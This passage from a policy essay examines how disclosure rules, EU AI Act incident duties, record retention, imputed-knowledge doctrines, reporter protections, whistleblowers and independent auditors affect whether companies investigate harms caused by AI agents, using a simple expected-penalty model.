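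What counts as an "unreasonable" delay is open to argument. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it gave the example of a board committee that deliberately postpones its meeting on materiality past the time it would normally need. A less obvious delay, such as waiting for one more expert, would be harder to challenge. Some companies announced attacks under a different heading that does not require them to decide whether an attack was material, and the SEC (2024) reminded them that they still had to decide.

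*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the SEC's rule. But a board can judge materiality with incomplete facts, whereas it may never be possible to establish why a chatbot gave one harmful answer. A duty to determine the cause without unreasonable delay would need a fallback, such as Part 21's interim report, for cases where an honest investigation does not find it.

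The SEC's rule may not last. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal or narrow it, according to freewritings.law. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) asks for the same changes for foreign companies.

### Investigating without destroying the evidence

Under Article 73(6) of the AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

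A fine for not investigating adds a new term to the model. Without it, a company that has already had to report a harm and would lose another $3 million by admitting fault does not investigate, because with the earlier figures the value of investigating is 0.3 × (1 − 3), or −$0.6 million. If a regulator checks one case in five and fines companies that have not investigated, a fine above $4 million is enough to change the decision. Raising F is less efficient, because the company pays F only if its system was at fault and someone proves it, while the regulator can impose the new fine without knowing the cause.

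But the duty to investigate begins only after a report, so a provider that never reports has no such duty under this paragraph. Reporting is also risky for the provider, since the authorities must respond within seven days and may order it to withdraw the product. A provider can also investigate badly on purpose. It could run the prompt fifty times when it needed thousands of runs, and an inspector would need some technical skill to object.

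The provider must also tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This wording comes from the EU's medical device rules, where the danger was that a manufacturer might cut open the only faulty pacemaker. Software can be copied, so testing need not destroy it. The greater danger is an update that overwrites the faulty version, which the wording covers poorly. The hospital's provider limited its agent to five cancellations before reporting anything, but it did so as a repair, not an investigation.

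Even if the ban did cover repairs, it would not require a provider to leave a dangerous agent running. The provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission, and the same paragraph requires corrective action. A provider could switch the agent off, save the old version, email the authority and install the repair within an afternoon. Legislators could make this order of steps explicit and apply it from the moment the provider hears of a serious harm.

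### Which records to keep

An investigation is possible only if the records still exist. For AI agents, a workable minimum would probably be to keep the full trace of each run, the permissions each agent used, the system's exact version and settings, and a copy of each retired version that an investigator can still run.

Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require those systems' automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. Suppose the average time between an agent's mistake and someone noticing the harm is 60 days, and the chance of noticing is the same every day. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would still have the relevant ones in 39% of cases, and one that deletes them after 180 days would have them in 95%. Logs would have to be kept much longer to investigate harms that take years to appear.

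The cost of storage is a poor excuse for deleting text. A run of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes, so a million runs need about 400 gigabytes, which costs roughly $10 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping retired models available is more expensive, because someone has to pay for the chips to run them. A provider that rents its model from another company would also need a contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions.

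Privacy is a better reason to delete records. A provider could delete conversations early but keep the commands, version numbers and document names, which reveal less about patients. Once someone reports a serious harm, the provider should stop deleting the records of that case, without waiting to confirm that the AI system caused the harm. Keeping only the records of reportable cases would not be enough. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inquiry found that nobody knew how many counterfeit parts American nuclear plants contained, because the NRC did not usually require plants to track them unless the problem was serious enough to report.

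Good records reduce the work of investigating, because the engineer has less to reconstruct. They also raise q, because a regulator can later run a test that the engineer didn't.

### What the law treats a company as knowing

American courts have two doctrines for companies that deny knowing something. Both can make F apply to a company that never reached a finding.

The first is wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as knowing that it was infringing a patent. The Court held that a wilfully blind company must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness, or even recklessness, is not enough.

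The provider that stopped its engineer's test took a deliberate step. But if she thought there was a 30% chance that the agent was at fault, a court might not call that a high probability. The doctrine works best when fault is likely, which is also when a company in the model has the most to lose by investigating. A cautious company can respond by stopping investigations earlier, before anyone has formed a view about fault.

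The second doctrine treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques to one teller at the same time. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but did not. A federal appeals court upheld its conviction and accepted that the doctrine applied even if no single employee understood the whole duty.

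By that reasoning, the hospital's provider would know about both the missing visits its support staff heard of and the batch of cancellations its engineers saw. Later courts have been more cautious. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a jury combine the innocent knowledge of several employees to prove that the contractor SAIC had knowingly made false claims.

Neither doctrine creates facts that nobody had. If no employee reran the task, combining what all the employees knew will not reveal the result. The 1983 General Motors ruling and the consumer product rule go further by covering what a company should have determined, but someone still has to prove what the company would have found. Imputed knowledge therefore works best alongside a duty to keep the evidence.

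### Protecting people who report

A law can make it less risky to know about a harm, rather than punish ignorance of it. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the American space agency NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can report the mistake to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend the pilot's licence. NASA removes the names before it shares the report.

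The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The system therefore lowers R for the pilot, but the FAA can still find the violation from radar records and other evidence.

NASA has received roughly two million reports, but it is unclear how many it would have received without the protection, especially as airlines now forward many reports from their own programmes. The comparison is clearer in Denmark, which in 2001 made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and largely free of punishment. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark made reporting compulsory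 at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the protection alone.

Reporting can be nearly complete when nobody fears blame, as with bird strikes. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. They also note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, from pilots to airport staff. They suggest that AI may need separate systems for learning from failures and for holding companies responsible.

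*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes an anonymous AI database, run by the American standards agency NIST and modelled on NASA's aviation database. This would be harder in AI than in aviation. An engineer who reports a fault has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator, and there are so few leading AI companies that readers might recognise one even with its name removed.

#### What the protection takes from victims

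American hospitals have a similar protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, and patients who sue generally cannot obtain that analysis. The protection does not cover medical records. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and 97% of those considered it valuable. This does not show that the arrangement prevents injuries, because hospitals would also value it if it mainly kept documents away from lawyers.

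A Florida hospital withheld some incident reports from the family of Marie Charles, who suffered a severe brain injury there. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of medical errors, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the federal law did not override it. Without such a right, injured patients may have their medical charts but no explanation of what went wrong.

This objection also bears on whether companies investigate. If protection lowers R but also hides the logs from victims, q falls too. In the earlier example, if q fell to zero, the company would investigate only if R were below about $0.33 million, instead of $1.8 million. Too much protection can reduce the incentive to investigate, which fits Guerrero and Innes's finding that sweeping immunity increased pollution.

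American law keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board out of lawsuits for damages but lets victims use its factual records. An AI law could make a similar compromise by protecting a provider's analysis and leaving the logs available. Victims would need more than logs, though, because only the provider can run the agent. The owner of a crashed aircraft can hire an engineer to examine the wreckage, but for a patient's lawyer to have an agent tested, a court would have to give the lawyer's expert supervised access to the saved version.

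### Discovery from outside

Others can raise q without waiting for the company to act, and employees are often the best placed to do so. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of those in health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the large reward probably explains some of the gap.

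A whistleblower can reveal only what someone inside knows. If the provider's engineer never runs her test, she can't report that the agent deleted the visits. She can report that a lawyer stopped her, but that breaks the law only if the law required the test. A duty to investigate therefore makes whistleblowing more useful. Existing whistleblower protections may also not cover her. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on the most serious risks, and forty missing appointments are much less serious than those.

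Independent investigators can look for what the company did not look for. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a public agency that would find the root causes of major AI incidents. Who appoints the investigators matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

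AI companies usually choose their own forensic investigators, often through their lawyers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers should require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. By the logic of the Gujarat experiment, the requirement would work better if the company did not pick the investigator.

The outside researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki relied on public traces the agents had left. Researchers with access to a model could test whether a known fault recurs, but they would still miss mistakes in a hospital's private calendar.

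Patients and their families sometimes notice incidents that professionals miss. Wei and Heim cite a study of one emergency department in which staff reports identified the most incidents, but reports from patients and relatives identified others. Under the EU's device rule, when a patient or doctor reports a suspected serious incident, the authority must tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer must then file its own report or explain why it need not, even if it has no record of the incident. The authority can reject the explanation and require a report.

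Article 73 of the AI Act has no such procedure, and adding one would help only people who know an AI system was involved. Dixon and Frase therefore want companies, professionals and the public all to report incidents, because each group misses some that another sees.

### A higher chance of discovery or higher fines

In the model, the chance of discovery (q) and the penalty (F) matter only as a product, so tripling either has the same effect. But raising q has some advantages that aren't in the model.

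A company cannot pay more than it has. If a start-up is worth $10 million, the $47 million penalty from the earlier example is no more of a deterrent than a $10 million one. The start-up would still not investigate at the original q of 0.1, but it would if q rose to about 0.47. Higher fines can also lead companies to hide evidence. If tripling F cut q by two-thirds in this way, the expected penalty would stay the same. A larger fine also does not help other hospitals learn about a fault if nobody discovers the harm.

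Evidence from criminology supports this. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns individuals and ordinary crime, and a company with lawyers and a budget may consider the size of a penalty more carefully than an individual offender would.

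But raising q is expensive. If regulators find harms mostly by reading the files of companies that investigated, they also give companies another reason not to create files, as Pfaff and Sanchirico showed. Regulators therefore have to be able to detect harms at companies that did not investigate, through victims' reports, outside tests and evidence that companies must keep whether or not they investigate. Raising both q and F moderately may be more realistic than raising either one a lot. With q at 0.2 and F at $24 million, the company in the example would investigate.

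Some harms leave almost no trace outside the provider's servers, so even generous funding for outsiders would barely raise q. A fine for failing to investigate is probably the better tool for these harms, because an inspector can impose it after finding no record of an investigation.
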